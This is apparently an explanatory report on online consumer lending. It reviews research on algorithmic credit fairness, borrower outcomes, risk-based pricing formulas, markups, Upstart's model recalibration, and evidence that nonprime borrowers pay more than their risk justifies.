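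Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, 15.2% of whose borrowers defaulted within a year. None of the models used sensitive characteristics directly. With logistic regression, the AUC was 0.734, and the approval rate for a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group was 67% of the rate for other applicants. A neural network, a more flexible kind of model, raised the AUC to 0.792 but lowered that ratio to 58%.

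A ratio of approvals does not show unfairness by itself, because the groups may differ in risk. But even among applicants who repaid, logistic regression approved the disadvantaged group 16.5 percentage points less often. Alcarva then rebuilt the model with some past loans weighted more than others, a method known as reweighing. This raised the ratio to 85 per 100 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. If this holds at other lenders, a lender could not easily argue that accuracy requires a large gap.

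Competition can also take away some of the gains. *Fintech Lending and Credit Market Competition* (Chu and Wei, 2024) uses a mathematical model in which an online lender enters a market with two banks. If the online lender judges applicants more accurately than the local bank, the bank risks lending to people its rival turned down. It may then refuse people it would once have accepted, leaving some good borrowers with less chance of a loan than before. Interest rates mostly fall, and in most cases credit reaches better borrowers overall. The model shows that some good borrowers can be harmed, but not how often this happens.

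In *When All Data Is Credit Data*, Aggarwal (2023) considers the promise of wider access to credit for lower-income people in the United Kingdom credible but "strictly bounded". Her reasons include that unsecured credit does little to reduce poverty and that better predictions may mainly bring affordable credit to people on higher incomes.

### Better off, or deeper in debt

A loan helps a borrower only if it leaves them better off than they would have been without it. Many people use online loans to pay off credit cards, and their finances tend to improve for the first few months. An early draft of *Winners and Losers of Marketplace Lending*, by Chava, Paradkar and Zhang, found that borrowers' card balances fell by 42% compared with those of neighbours who had similar credit records and had not got the bank credit they wanted. The borrowers' credit scores rose by 21 points. Banks then raised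 their card limits, and within a year their card balances had returned to their original level, while they still had an online loan to repay.

Chava, Ganduri and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of marketplace lending on consumers’ future borrowing capacities and borrowing outcomes*, report that marketplace borrowers had lower credit scores and more defaults in the long run than similar people who applied for bank loans. In another draft, Chava and Paradkar found that credit card defaults rose most sharply among subprime borrowers.

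Balyuk (2019), in *Financial Innovation and Borrowers*, also found that banks extend more credit to people who take out such loans, especially those with poor credit histories. Unlike Chava and Paradkar, she considers that the loan may be a useful signal, because another lender has vetted the borrower. But if banks are responding only to the temporary rise in the score after the cards are paid down, the extra credit is not good news, because they are lending more to people whose finances have hardly changed.

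Dore and Mach (2019), in *Marketplace Lending and Consumer Credit Outcomes*, matched Prosper loan applications to credit records and found that borrowers later owed more than non-borrowers but fell behind on payments less often. Some of the difference may reflect who got the loans, because the non-borrowers include people Prosper or its investors turned down.

Comparisons with bank customers have the opposite weakness, since people who borrow online may already be heading for trouble. Di Maggio and Yao (2021), in *Fintech Borrowers*, found that online borrowers default more than neighbours with the same characteristics who use traditional lenders, and that any saving on the cost of credit is short-lived because their debts grow. Their 2019 draft used a 2015 court ruling, which exposed many fintech loans in New York, Connecticut and Vermont to state rate caps, to separate the effect of the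 loan from the kind of person who takes it. Riskier borrowers there got about 17% less fintech credit, banks did not fill the gap, and both debts and missed payments fell. This suggests that some people were better off without the loans, although those who still got loans after the ruling may have been safer to begin with. Di Maggio and Yao also cite a study of the same ruling by Danisewicz and Elard, who linked the loss of access to personal bankruptcies.

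*Invisible Primes*, which Di Maggio co-wrote, reached a much more positive result. Low-score applicants who got an Upstart loan were 1.2 percentage points less likely to default on a credit card within a year than similar applicants Upstart refused, compared with a default rate of 17%. They were also slightly more likely to buy a first home. The researchers then compared people just on either side of Upstart's automatic limits, such as the rule against lending to anyone whose debt-to-income ratio exceeds 50%. The estimated benefits were far larger, including a fall of about 20% in card defaults, which would exceed the default rate itself if it means percentage points. Only about one in five applicants just under the debt limit got a loan, so this method magnifies small differences between the two groups, and the 1.2-point estimate is safer.

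The studies may disagree partly because they looked at different lenders. Di Maggio and Yao found that fintech lenders mostly relied on ordinary credit-report information, whereas Upstart used much more. The length of follow-up also matters, because Upstart could check the records of refused applicants for only 12 months, about as long as card balances took to climb back in the study by Chava, Paradkar and Zhang. The Upstart results could therefore be correct but miss later defaults.

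Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a first fintech loan in India raised a person's chance of getting any formal credit over the next four years by 13.7 percentage points. That is a large gain for someone who would otherwise depend on a local moneylender, but the estimate does not measure whether borrowers could afford the additional credit.

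## How a risk estimate becomes an interest rate

Once a lender has estimated how likely an applicant is to default, it can work out the lowest interest rate at which the loan would break even. It usually offers a higher rate, and the difference depends on how much profit it wants and what other loans the borrower could get.

### The break-even rate

The simplest case is a one-year loan that the borrower either repays in full, with interest, or does not repay at all. Let p be the probability of default, r the interest rate and c the cost of funding and running the loan, as a share of the amount lent. For each dollar lent, the lender spends 1 + c. It collects 1 + r from the borrowers who repay, who are a fraction 1 − p of the total. It breaks even when

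(1 − p)(1 + r) = 1 + c

or, solved for the rate, when r = (1 + c) / (1 − p) − 1.

If c is 10% and the default risk is 10%, the break-even rate is 22.2%. A lender that makes 100 such loans of $1,000 spends $110,000 and recovers it from the 90 borrowers who repay $1,222 each. More than half of their interest covers the losses on the ten loans that defaulted. At a default risk of 15%, the break-even rate is 29.4%.

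A wrong risk estimate therefore produces a wrong price. If the model estimates a 15% risk of default when the true risk is 10%, a person who borrows $5,000 and repays it pays about $359 too much over the year, even if the lender adds no profit. An error of the same size costs riskier borrowers more, because extra defaults add to the losses and leave fewer people to cover them. If the model estimates 30% when the true risk is 25%, the break-even rate rises from 46.7% to 57.1%, which adds $524 to the cost of the same loan.

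Most online loans are repaid in monthly instalments over several years, and people who default have usually paid something first. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large US platform that prices personal loans without human intervention accounts for this. For each month, the lender subtracts what it expects to recover from the balance still owed, then multiplies the result by the chance of default in that month. It adds up the months and divides by the original loan to get the share it expects to lose. Suppose a woman borrows $5,000 and has a 10% chance of defaulting when she still owes $3,000, of which the lender would recover $500. The expected loss is $250, or 5% of the loan, which is half of what the one-year formula gives.

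Early repayment also affects the interest rate, because it reduces the interest a lender collects to cover other borrowers' defaults. When borrowers began repaying faster in 2025, Upstart's models raised rates to compensate, according to the company's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

### Why small loans cost more

Fixed costs, such as identity checks, raise the break-even interest rate most on small loans. A $50 cost is 1% of a $5,000 loan but 16.7% of a $300 loan. If other costs are 10% of the loan and the default risk is 10%, a lender must charge 23.3% on a one-year $5,000 loan and 40.7% on a one-year $300 loan just to break even. A high APR on a small loan is therefore not by itself an overcharge.

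The effect is much stronger if the loan is also short. Over two weeks, a $50 cost on a $300 loan equals an APR of about 435%, before the lender has paid for funding or defaults. According to Anders and Skiba (2022), a $300, 14-day payday loan (a small loan due on the borrower's next payday) usually carries a charge of 15–20%, or $45 to $60, which is 300–500% a year. If the loan costs $50 to make, the lender may earn nothing at that price. If software has cut the cost to $10, that cost is equivalent to an APR of only about 87%, and the rest of the charge goes to funding, defaults and markup. The borrower sees the same APR in both cases, so an outsider cannot tell whether she is paying too much without knowing the lender's costs and losses.

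Fixed costs justify less of the fee on a repeat loan, because the lender does not have to find the customer or check her identity again. If she pays the same fee on her sixth loan as on her first, the lender's markup has probably grown.

### The most profitable markup

A lender that raises its rate above break-even earns more on each loan but makes fewer loans. Suppose each extra point of interest cuts the number of people who accept by a proportion s. With a markup of m points, the number who accept is proportional to e^(−sm), so profit is proportional to m × e^(−sm). Profit peaks where its slope, (1 − sm) × e^(−sm), is zero, so the most profitable markup is about 1/s points.

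The invented figures below are for 100 applicants who would each take a one-year, $1,000 loan at the break-even rate. The table leaves out defaults because they would shrink every profit figure in the same proportion.

| Markup | Loans if s = 0.2 | Profit if s = 0.2 | Loans if s = 0.5 | Profit if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 67 | $1,340 | 37 | $740 |
| 5 points | 37 | $1,840 | 8 | $410 |
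| 8 points | 20 | $1,620 | 2 | $150 |

The best markup for the lender is five points when borrowers are slow to walk away and two points when they are quick to, whatever their default risk. Two people might each have a 10% default risk and a break-even rate of 22.2%. One compares five offers on her phone. The other has only one offer after two refusals, and his bill is due tomorrow. A lender that guessed s at 0.5 for her and 0.2 for him would quote them 24.2% and 27.2%. On $5,000 borrowed for a year, he would pay $150 more than she would for the same risk.

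Competition limits markups, because a rival can profitably undercut a lender with a large markup if the borrower sees the rival's offer. Another limit is that safer borrowers tend to leave first when the rate rises, since they have better alternatives. The remaining group is then riskier than the lender planned for, so some of what looks like markup may be the cost of lending to them. DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis (2021) studied this problem using an experiment in which a large fintech lender randomly varied its interest rates. They found that what lenders cannot observe about borrowers distorts prices a great deal, but that the overall loss to society was small, particularly among people with high credit scores.

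### Do poorer borrowers react to the rate?

If poorer borrowers care little about the interest rate, s is low for them and lenders have a reason to charge them more. Some experiments suggest that this is the case. A British credit card company that served subprime customers raised the rate at random on some existing accounts. Alan and Loranth (2013) found that an increase of five percentage points cut the average customer's monthly demand for credit by only £3.40. Only low-risk customers who had used up their card limits cut back significantly. However, the cardholders in this experiment already owed the money, and it is easier to refuse a new loan than to pay off a balance.

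A South African lender tested new loans by sending clients offers at random rates. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit, reports that cutting the rate by almost three-quarters, from the highest normal level to the lowest, raised the share who borrowed by only 2.6 percentage points. J-PAL, another research organisation, puts that rise at 31% of the starting level. Clients offered rates above the lender's standard ones were 36% less likely to apply. Higher rates also reduced repayment, so raising them would have lost the lender money.

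One explanation is that the clients knew what the lender normally charged and were unwilling to pay more. If so, the result may not apply to online lending, where each applicant sees a personal rate and has no standard price to compare it with.

*Elasticities of Demand for Consumer Credit* (2005), a paper on the same experiment, found that loan length affected how much people borrowed far more than the interest rate did, especially among those with lower incomes. This makes sense for someone who has to fit the payment into a tight monthly budget. A $5,000 loan at 20% over three years costs $186 a month. At 25% over five years it costs $147 a month, but the borrower pays $2,116 more in total. A lender could therefore raise its rate without losing such customers by giving them longer to repay.

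The best evidence that poorer borrowers respond to interest rates comes from Mexico, where the largest microlender, Compartamos, randomly set different rates across 80 regions for 29 months. Karlan and Zinman's *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit* found that a 10% lower rate raised the amount borrowed by about 11% in the first year and 29% in the third. If the amount borrowed is treated like acceptances in the formula above, the most profitable markup at a 50% rate is about 45 points for a lender that looks one year ahead and 17 points for one that looks three years ahead. Borrowers took time to react, so a lender that looked only at the first year would have underestimated their response to price. Competition did little to help, since rival lenders did not cut their own rates.

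None of these experiments involved American online borrowers, and they measured reactions to one lender's price, not how many lenders people compared. Coots and colleagues tested how shopping around affected the US platform's profits by estimating what its returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. The differences in profit by race and sex were much the same. They did not compare borrowers by income, so it is still unclear whether poorer people shop less for online loans.

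### Overestimated risk, and a model that overreacted

A loan's price can exceed what risk and cost justify for several reasons. A model may overestimate the borrower's risk, or the lender may charge everyone in a broad band of scores the same price. Competition may be weak, or funding may be expensive. The lender may also deliberately charge more to people it expects to accept the higher price.

A lender can overestimate risk without intending to. Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 loans from 2019 and found that loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers rebuilt a model from the same data, and it slightly overestimated women's risk of default. Among borrowers who paid the same APR, women also defaulted less often than men. US law forbids lenders from using an applicant's sex to correct the error. Lenders may underestimate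 poorer borrowers' risk on average, as the credit scores that Bakker and colleagues studied do, but reliable payers among them can still be overcharged.

Models can also misjudge every borrower's risk at once. Upstart adjusts its estimates for the state of the economy and publishes an index of the effect, which rises when otherwise identical loans become more likely to default. The index was between 1.4 and 1.5 for most of 2025 and rose by almost 0.2 during the summer. In the one-year formula, a rise from 1.4 to 1.6 would increase a 10% default risk to 11.4% and the break-even rate from 22.2% to 24.2%. As a result of the summer increase, Upstart's models approved fewer people, raised rates and sometimes offered smaller loans. The share of rate requests that ended in a loan fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third, although applications were at a three-year high.

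The index soon came back down. Dave Girouard, then chief executive, told investors the model was "maybe overreacting". His co-founder Paul Gu attributed part of the reaction to sampling error. Upstart has a lot of data, but the latest repayments from any one kind of borrower are still a small sample of the economy. The company said it had since found ways to cut this measurement error by about half. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that an analyst at Jefferies called the explanation confusing and said it contrasted with the overall market.

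It is unclear how much control people had over the model. Girouard said that Upstart does not overrule it, while Gu said that the company had knowingly chosen to be a little more conservative. Gu also defended responding quickly to bad news. This was reasonable, because if the summer's warning signs had been real, a slow model would have lent at rates that were too low and left investors with the losses.

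Upstart did not say how much rates rose. According to Girouard, people with very high scores got slightly higher rates, while people with low scores were refused. The poorest applicants were therefore probably more likely to be refused a loan than to overpay for one. Those who borrowed at the higher rate kept it after the index recovered, unless they refinanced. A borrower who got a quote that August had no obvious way to learn that part of her rate might have been due to measurement error. In April 2026 a shareholder sued Upstart, alleging that it had lost revenue by calibrating its Model 22 too conservatively, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026).

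When a lender overestimates a borrower's risk, competition protects the borrower only if they find and take a better offer elsewhere. The overpriced loans that go through are therefore mostly to people who had no other offer or did not look for one.

### Score cutoffs

A lender may also estimate risk well but ignore much of the estimate when it sets the price. Suppose it puts everyone with a score below 660 in one band, where the average default risk is 12%, and everyone else in another, where it is 4%. With c at 10%, the break-even rates for the two bands are 25% and 14.6%. A woman with a score of 655, a steady job and few debts has a default risk of 6%. A rate of 17% would cover that risk, but she pays 25%. A man with a score of 600 and a risk of 20% also pays 25%, although the lender would need 37.5% to break even on his loan, so she is helping to pay for it.

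Johnson, Ben-David and colleagues (2023), in *FinTech Lending with LowTech Pricing*, found that interest rates on fintech personal loans responded only weakly to default risk within the prime and nonprime groups, so lenders earned less on the riskier loans. In their 2023 ProMarket summary, they report that nonprime borrowers paid significantly more than prime borrowers with the same default risk. They attribute this to limited competition or to the lenders' reliance on banks to fund nonprime loans. Score cutoffs do not harm everyone below them, because the riskiest borrowers in the band get a discount relative to their risk.

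### Weak competition and expensive funding

Lenders seem to compete hardest for people with good credit. In the same 2025 call, Upstart's finance chief described the market for borrowers with credit scores of 720 and above as very competitive. Girouard said Upstart's home-loan rates for the most creditworthy borrowers were up to three percentage points lower than those of other fintech companies. Someone with a score of 600 may get fewer offers, and a lender that knows this has less reason to cut its markup.

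More lenders do not help borrowers much if the lenders all use the same software. Suppose that each of two lenders has a one-in-five chance of badly overestimating an applicant's risk. She gets two bad quotes 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if both use the same model. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) proves a related result about firms that use software to predict what customers are willing to pay. In its mathematical model, customers are more likely to pay high prices when rival firms' predictions are more correlated, even without any agreement between the firms. The paper does not cover errors about default, but lenders' predictions may also be correlated, since lenders rely on the same few credit agencies and some buy the same tools.

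If a lender's funding and running costs are 13% instead of 10%, the break-even rate on a loan with 10% risk rises from 22.2% to 25.6%. Banks can often draw on cheap deposits, while a company such as Upstart borrows to fund the loans it keeps and sells others to investors. Upstart has paid a benchmark rate plus 2.8 percentage points on one of its credit lines. Over 12 quarters of lending, its loans returned an average of 6.08 points more than US Treasury bonds, according to Upstart's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026).

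Whether the borrower overpays depends on how one counts that return. For Upstart, it is a cost of raising money and so part of c. For the investor, it is partly compensation for the chance that a recession wipes out the gain and partly profit. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied also aimed for a higher return on loans with higher expected losses, so riskier borrowers paid a larger markup. This may be a fair reward for riskier lending, but it would be an overcharge if investors would have accepted less and the lender kept the difference.

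### What lenders disclose about demand-based pricing

Lenders rarely explain how they set their markups, and a borrower sees only her own rate. The clearest public evidence that a large online lender considers more than risk when setting prices comes from Upstart's investor calls. Gu said that in the third quarter of 2025 the company launched a machine-learning model to optimise its take rate, which is roughly its fees as a share of the loan. He said Upstart meant to "capture value in relation to the value that we create for our borrowers". He expected the company to earn more where its improved models already gave it an edge and to become more competitive where it was still building one.

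Upstart's fee setting seems to resemble the 1/s rule. Customers are less likely to leave over a larger fee when Upstart's offer is much better than a rival's, and when the offers are close, Upstart has to take less. But Upstart did not disclose which facts about a borrower the model uses, and it may set fees for broad groups of customers. A borrower who paid a higher fee could still be getting the cheapest loan available to her.

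Setting prices on factors besides risk can also lower rates. In the fourth quarter, Upstart gave more weight to the profit it expected from a customer's future loans. It therefore accepted lower fees now, and the share of fee revenue left after direct costs fell from 57% to 53%. The lower fees go to people the company expects to borrow again, which may favour customers with good prospects. Gu also said that prime borrowers and secured loans bring in lower take rates, but he did not say why. One possible reason is that larger loans spread fixed costs more thinly, and another is that rivals compete harder for prime customers. Only the second would suggest that other borrowers are overcharged.

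The target returns that the other platform gave Coots and colleagues depended on expected loss alone. This is evidence that not every online lender sets rates according to demand, though the loans date from 2019. Lenders can learn how customers react to different rates without telling anyone, as the experiments in Britain, South Africa and the United States show. A company that varies its rates at random can estimate s for any group it can identify.

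### The algorithmic-harm argument

A lender that knows how people react to a price may also learn who is making a mistake. In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) conclude that, compared with charging everyone the same price, using software to adjust the price or the product to each customer generally helps people who are well informed and judge the product sensibly, but often harms people who lack information or have biases. Most earlier work on algorithms looked at discrimination by race and sex. They think algorithms will often reduce such discrimination in consumer markets, and they want policymakers to look also at customers who misunderstand what they are buying.

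Bar-Gill and Sunstein's 2025 book *Algorithmic Harm* mentions unrealistic optimism and a focus on the short term as biases that sellers could exploit, and both are plausible among borrowers. Suppose a loan costs a lender $250 to provide and the standard charge is $500. One customer expects to pay the loan off early and thinks it is worth $700 to him, but it is really worth $400. At the standard charge he loses $100. If software detects his optimism and the lender charges him $680, he loses $280.

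A second customer understands the loan, and it is worth $350 to her. She does not borrow at the standard charge. If the lender can offer her a personal price of $300, she gains $50 and the lender earns $50. This is the main reply to the argument, and Bar-Gill accepts it. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), he calls prices that reflect people's income and tastes reasonable, because more people can then afford to buy. He objects to charging someone more because of a bias. In a 2026 response to their critics, Bar-Gill and Sunstein discuss the benefits of personal prices and the drawbacks of forbidding them.

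Poorer people will pay less for most goods, so a seller who adjusts prices to income would give them a discount, but this is less certain for loans. A poor family with a broken boiler and no savings may accept a rate that a richer family would refuse, because it has no other way to pay for the repair. Software that learned to set rates by willingness to pay could therefore charge the poor more, even if they understood the terms. The Mexican evidence suggests the opposite, at least over several years, so a lender planning for the long term might find it profitable to charge them less.

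Bar-Gill and colleagues propose making algorithms more transparent and limiting how much results may differ between poorly informed and well-informed customers. They doubt that customer tools such as price-comparison apps would be enough. Such a limit is hard to apply to credit because a regulator would have to identify the poorly informed borrowers, and a lender that collected the data to comply would also know whom it could overcharge.

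## Do poorer borrowers pay too much for online loans?

Many Americans with credit scores below 660 paid more for online loans made between 2014 and 2020 than their risk of default explains. It is harder to say how much of the difference was an overcharge, because lenders may also pay more to fund loans to these borrowers. It is also unclear whether poor people paid too much, because researchers have sorted borrowers by credit score, race and sex, but rarely by income.

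### The jump at a score of 660

Johnson and colleagues used records of 7.4 million unsecured personal loans from seven of the largest US online lenders, which made roughly 70% of such loans. To make the loans comparable, they kept only three-year loans for round sums, which probably exclude fees, and dropped loans with imprecise scores or missing details. This left 2.3 million loans, with an average size of $11,898 and an average rate of 16.3%. Three-quarters of the borrowers wanted to consolidate other debts.

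Borrowers with FICO scores of 660 to 664 paid about 17% on average, while those with scores of 655 to 659 paid about 25%. The gap between neighboring score bands was much smaller everywhere else on the scale, and borrowers' incomes did not jump at the same point. In the full set of loans, this gap in what borrowers paid was about two percentage points smaller.

People just below the line also fell behind more often in the first year, by 4.4 to 4.9 percentage points, so part of the jump may be a fair price for risk. But the high rate may have widened this gap by driving away safer people who could borrow elsewhere. Even after the extra losses, loans just below the line returned 6.3 percentage points a year more than loans just above it.

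To compare people further from the line, Johnson and colleagues estimated each borrower's chance of falling behind within a year. Their model used the credit score, income, the size and purpose of the loan, and credit-report details such as the age of the oldest account. For each month, they built it only from loans at least a year old, so it used only information lenders could have had at the time. Prime and nonprime borrowers overlapped where the estimated risk was between 6% and 13%. In that range, nonprime borrowers paid 26.5% on average and prime borrowers 15.5%. Nonprime loans were smaller and slightly riskier, which explains part of the 11-point gap. After allowing for both, the gap was still 7.3 points, which the researchers describe as a 45% premium.

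They then tested whether something other than overcharging could explain the gap. Nonprime borrowers were slightly more likely to repay early, which costs lenders interest, but allowing for this left the gap at 7.3 points. Nonprime borrowers might also carry a hidden risk that shows only in a crisis. When the pandemic began, however, the share of loans with late payments rose from 10.2% to 12.7% among prime borrowers and only from 11.6% to 12.9% among nonprime borrowers of similar risk. This is weak evidence of what would happen in an ordinary recession, because in 2020 lenders let many people postpone payments and the government sent households money (Nair and Beiseitov, 2023, *The Role of FinTech in Unsecured Consumer Lending to Low- and Moderate-Income Individuals*).

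The comparison also doesn't account for which lender made each loan. Some of the gap may arise because people with scores below 660 end up at more expensive companies, not because any one company raises its price below that score. In November 2021, Johnson and colleagues looked up the minimum scores that lenders publish. None of the banks on their list accepted scores below 660, while many online lenders did. Borrowers pay the extra either way, but better software would do little for them if the main problem is that few lenders will accept them.

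### Building a fair price

To measure the overcharge, Johnson and colleagues needed to estimate what each loan should have cost, which they call the counterfactual rate. They first looked for loans whose prices seemed to match their risk. Among prime borrowers with an estimated risk of 0% to 4%, rates ran from about 7.5% to nearly 14%, but the loans returned about 5% a year whatever the risk, because the higher rates only offset the extra defaults.

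The researchers then fitted a straight line to the interest rates and risks of these 293,596 loans, and found that rates rose by 1.17 points for each extra point of risk. They extended the line to riskier borrowers, both prime and nonprime, and treated the rate on the line as fair. By this standard, a borrower with a 10% risk should pay seven points more than one with a 4% risk. Actual rates in the nonprime group rose by only 0.22 points per point of risk, so the same difference in risk would have added 1.3 points.

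On average, nonprime borrowers paid 4.3 percentage points more than the counterfactual rate, and prime borrowers paid 0.5 points less. Over 83% of nonprime borrowers paid too much. The safest of them paid as much as 12.3 points too much, but the excess shrank as risk rose, and the riskiest paid 4.6 points too little. Where the two groups overlapped in risk, nonprime borrowers paid about eight points too much and prime borrowers paid 1.1 points too little.

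Johnson and colleagues estimate that the overcharge cost these safer nonprime borrowers $500 in the first year and $1,000 over the whole loan. The total looks a little high because they applied the extra percentage points of interest to the original loan amount for the equivalent of two years, although the balance shrinks every month. With ordinary monthly payments over three years, the group's average loan of $5,344 costs about $800 more at 26.5% than at 18.5%. The 39% of the group who repaid early lost less than that.

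### How much of the gap is cost?

The counterfactual rate assumes that a 5% return is enough on every loan. That return has to cover the lender's funding and running costs, which Johnson and colleagues could not observe. If investors want more than 5% for holding riskier loans, the fair rate is higher and the overcharge smaller. The next table subtracts an extra required return from the researchers' estimates. The overcharge would actually fall by slightly more than this, because borrowers who repay have to cover the extra return for those who don't.

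| Required return above 5% | Overcharge, average nonprime borrower | Overcharge, nonprime borrower as safe as prime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 points | 8 points |
| 2 points | 2.3 points | 6 points |
| 4 points | 0.3 points | 4 points |
| 8 points | 3.7 points too little | None |

A required return two to four points above the benchmark is plausible. Upstart's recent loans returned about six points more than Treasury bonds. Treasury bonds mostly yielded 1% to 3% between 2014 and 2019, so a similar premium then would have meant a return of 7% to 9%. In that case, the average overcharge would be small or zero, but the safer nonprime borrowers would still have paid four to six points too much.

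The benchmark could also be too low. Johnson and colleagues themselves suggest that online lenders have to match banks' low prices for prime customers and make up the difference on nonprime loans. If so, the safest prime loans were underpriced, and a benchmark based on them makes every other loan look more overpriced than it was.

A straight line probably also sets the fair rate too low for risky borrowers. In the one-year formula, the break-even rate rises more steeply as risk increases. A line that fits the formula between 2% and 4% risk falls about one percentage point short at 13% risk and four points short at 20%. Johnson and colleagues count nonprime borrowers with risks of up to 20% as overpaying, so the 83% figure is probably too high.

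Small loans also raise the fair rate. Upstart currently spends $277 to find, check and service each borrower, which is 5.2% of the average loan in the safer nonprime group but 2.3% of the $12,102 average loan to prime borrowers of similar risk. Spread over a three-year loan, the difference raises the fair rate by up to two percentage points a year. The 7.3-point gap between similar borrowers is adjusted for loan size, but the counterfactual rate is not.

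The overcharge could also be larger than estimated. The data leave out origination fees, which would add to the overcharge if nonprime borrowers pay higher ones. The estimated risks include any defaults that high rates helped to cause. At a fair rate, nonprime borrowers would have defaulted somewhat less often, which would make the fair rate lower still.

The average overcharge of four points is therefore uncertain, but the gap between equally risky borrowers is much better supported. Where the two groups' estimated risks overlapped, nonprime loans returned 8.2% a year after defaults and prime loans 3.1%. A risk premium cannot explain this gap, since the estimated risks were similar. Hidden risk, which DeFusco and colleagues showed can distort online loan prices, cannot easily explain it either, because the returns already reflect what borrowers repaid. Funding costs might explain some of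 it. Bank rules require more capital against loans to people with low scores, which can make those loans more expensive to fund. In that case, a safe borrower with a score of 650 pays more because of the capital rule, even if the lender keeps none of the difference.

### A low score is not a low income

The median borrower in the sample earned $62,500, almost the same as the median US household in 2018. If lenders recorded only the applicant's own income, many borrowers' households were better off than average. Di Maggio and Yao also found, in an early draft, that fintech borrowers tended to have higher incomes and live in richer neighbourhoods.

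In the sample, the riskiest nonprime borrowers earned the least, $47,621 on average, but also overpaid the least. The safer nonprime borrowers overpaid the most and earned $54,035, about the same as prime borrowers of similar risk, who earned $53,443. These averages are inconsistent with the $73,446 that Johnson and colleagues report for the whole sample, so the comparison between groups is more useful than the dollar amounts.

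One reason to expect this pattern is that, in the researchers' model, a lower income raises the estimated risk, and nonprime rates hardly responded to risk. If two people with scores of 640 are otherwise alike and pay the same rate, but one earns $30,000 and the other $80,000, the poorer one is the riskier borrower, so she gets the better price for her risk. The credit scores that Bakker and colleagues studied also err in favour of people from poorer families.

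Poor borrowers can still lose overall, because more of them are on the expensive side of the line. Bakker and colleagues put the average VantageScore at 630 for people whose parents were in the poorest fifth by income and 740 for people whose parents were in the richest fifth. A low-income borrower with a score of 650 and steady habits probably pays far too much, while one with a score of 605 and several missed bills may pay too little. How much poor borrowers overpay or underpay on average depends on how many are like each of these two, and Johnson and colleagues did not estimate that average.

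Their sample also contains nobody with a credit score below 600, although subprime borrowers now take more than a third of new personal loans. It leaves out people without a score too, who make up about 40% of low-income consumers according to a CFPB estimate cited by Nair and Beiseitov. The best study of online loan prices therefore mostly excludes online lenders' poorest customers.

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used credit score with their own machine-learning model and found that the score misclassified many people, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers and improved their standing. A lender that priced by the old score may therefore have overcharged some low-income people. This seems to conflict with the finding by Bakker and colleagues that scores make people from poor families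 look too safe. But the two papers define disadvantage differently, and a borrower can rank higher against other people without having a lower predicted risk of default. Neither paper measures what borrowers paid for loans.

### Comparing what lenders earn

Coots and colleagues looked at lenders' profits, using a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed for detecting discrimination. If a lender prices every loan correctly for its risk, all groups of borrowers should be about equally profitable. A group that brings in more profit has probably paid more than its risk justified.

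Suppose a lender makes 100 one-year loans of $1,000 to each of two groups, all at 20%. In the first group, eight people default without paying anything, and the lender collects $110,400, a return of 10.4%. In the second, 13 people default without paying anything, and the return is 4.4%. Both groups were charged the same rate, but the first was overcharged relative to the second.

Comparing default rates alone would not show whether poorer borrowers pay too much. A lender might accept everyone with an estimated default risk below 10%. If a larger share of one group's borrowers are just under that limit, that group will default more often, even though the lender treated everyone alike. Comparing profits largely avoids this problem, because a fair price should already cover the difference in risk.

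Comparing price quotes does not show whether borrowers are overcharged either. The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, found that Upstart would charge a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, nearly $3,499 more over five years than a similar New York University graduate. Upstart replied, according to Inside Higher Ed, that its average rates for every racial and ethnic group were lower than a traditional model would give. Neither side showed how often graduates of the two universities repay.

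Coots and colleagues applied the test to 79,251 loans from one US platform in 2019, adding up each group's monthly payments to calculate the yearly return. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned more than loans to men. By this test, the platform gave Black borrowers a relatively good price and women a relatively bad one.

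| Group | Average APR | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 20.2% | 13.4% |
| White borrowers | 19.4% | 10.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Black borrowers paid slightly more than white borrowers, but not enough to cover their extra defaults. Women paid almost the same as men although they defaulted less. The researchers' rebuilt risk model underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's, which may explain these results. Models can make such errors when their data leave out something that affects repayment. Coots and colleagues mention help from family and friends as one possible missing factor.

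The platform earned less from Black borrowers and from men, even though its target returns for them were among the highest. Its higher targets for riskier loans therefore do not explain the differences.

Differences in shopping around do not seem to explain the gaps either, but the researchers' check relies heavily on the assumption that every approved applicant in a set of applications from 2021 to 2023 took a loan. Only 14.7% did, and the rest may have differed from them in ways the model could not account for. Acceptance was higher among Hispanic applicants (18.8%) and Black applicants (16.4%) than among white applicants (13.4%). Hispanic and Black applicants may have had fewer other offers, but these figures cannot confirm that.

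Adding race and sex to the model would have corrected the errors, but US lending law forbids it. The average APR for Black borrowers would have risen by 0.8 percentage points, and their approval rate would have fallen by about three points. Women's approval rate would have risen by about 1.5 points. The correction would have made loans more expensive for Black borrowers because they default more often as a group, including for those who always pay on time.

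The profit test covers only people who got loans, so a lender that refused creditworthy Black applicants at random but priced loans to the others fairly would pass. The platform did not ask applicants their race or sex, but inferred both from names and, for race, addresses. Errors in those guesses tend to hide real differences. The test also detects only whether one group was overcharged relative to another. If competition would have pushed returns down to 5%, every group in the study paid too much, and the test would not detect it.

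Coots and colleagues did not compare borrowers by income. That would be easier than comparing them by race, because lenders already ask for applicants' income and researchers would not have to guess it. A researcher with the same records could divide borrowers into income groups, calculate the lender's return on each and allow for its higher targets on risky loans. If the lender still earned several percentage points more on the poorest group, that would be strong evidence that poorer borrowers pay too much relative to others.

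### Two studies of mortgages

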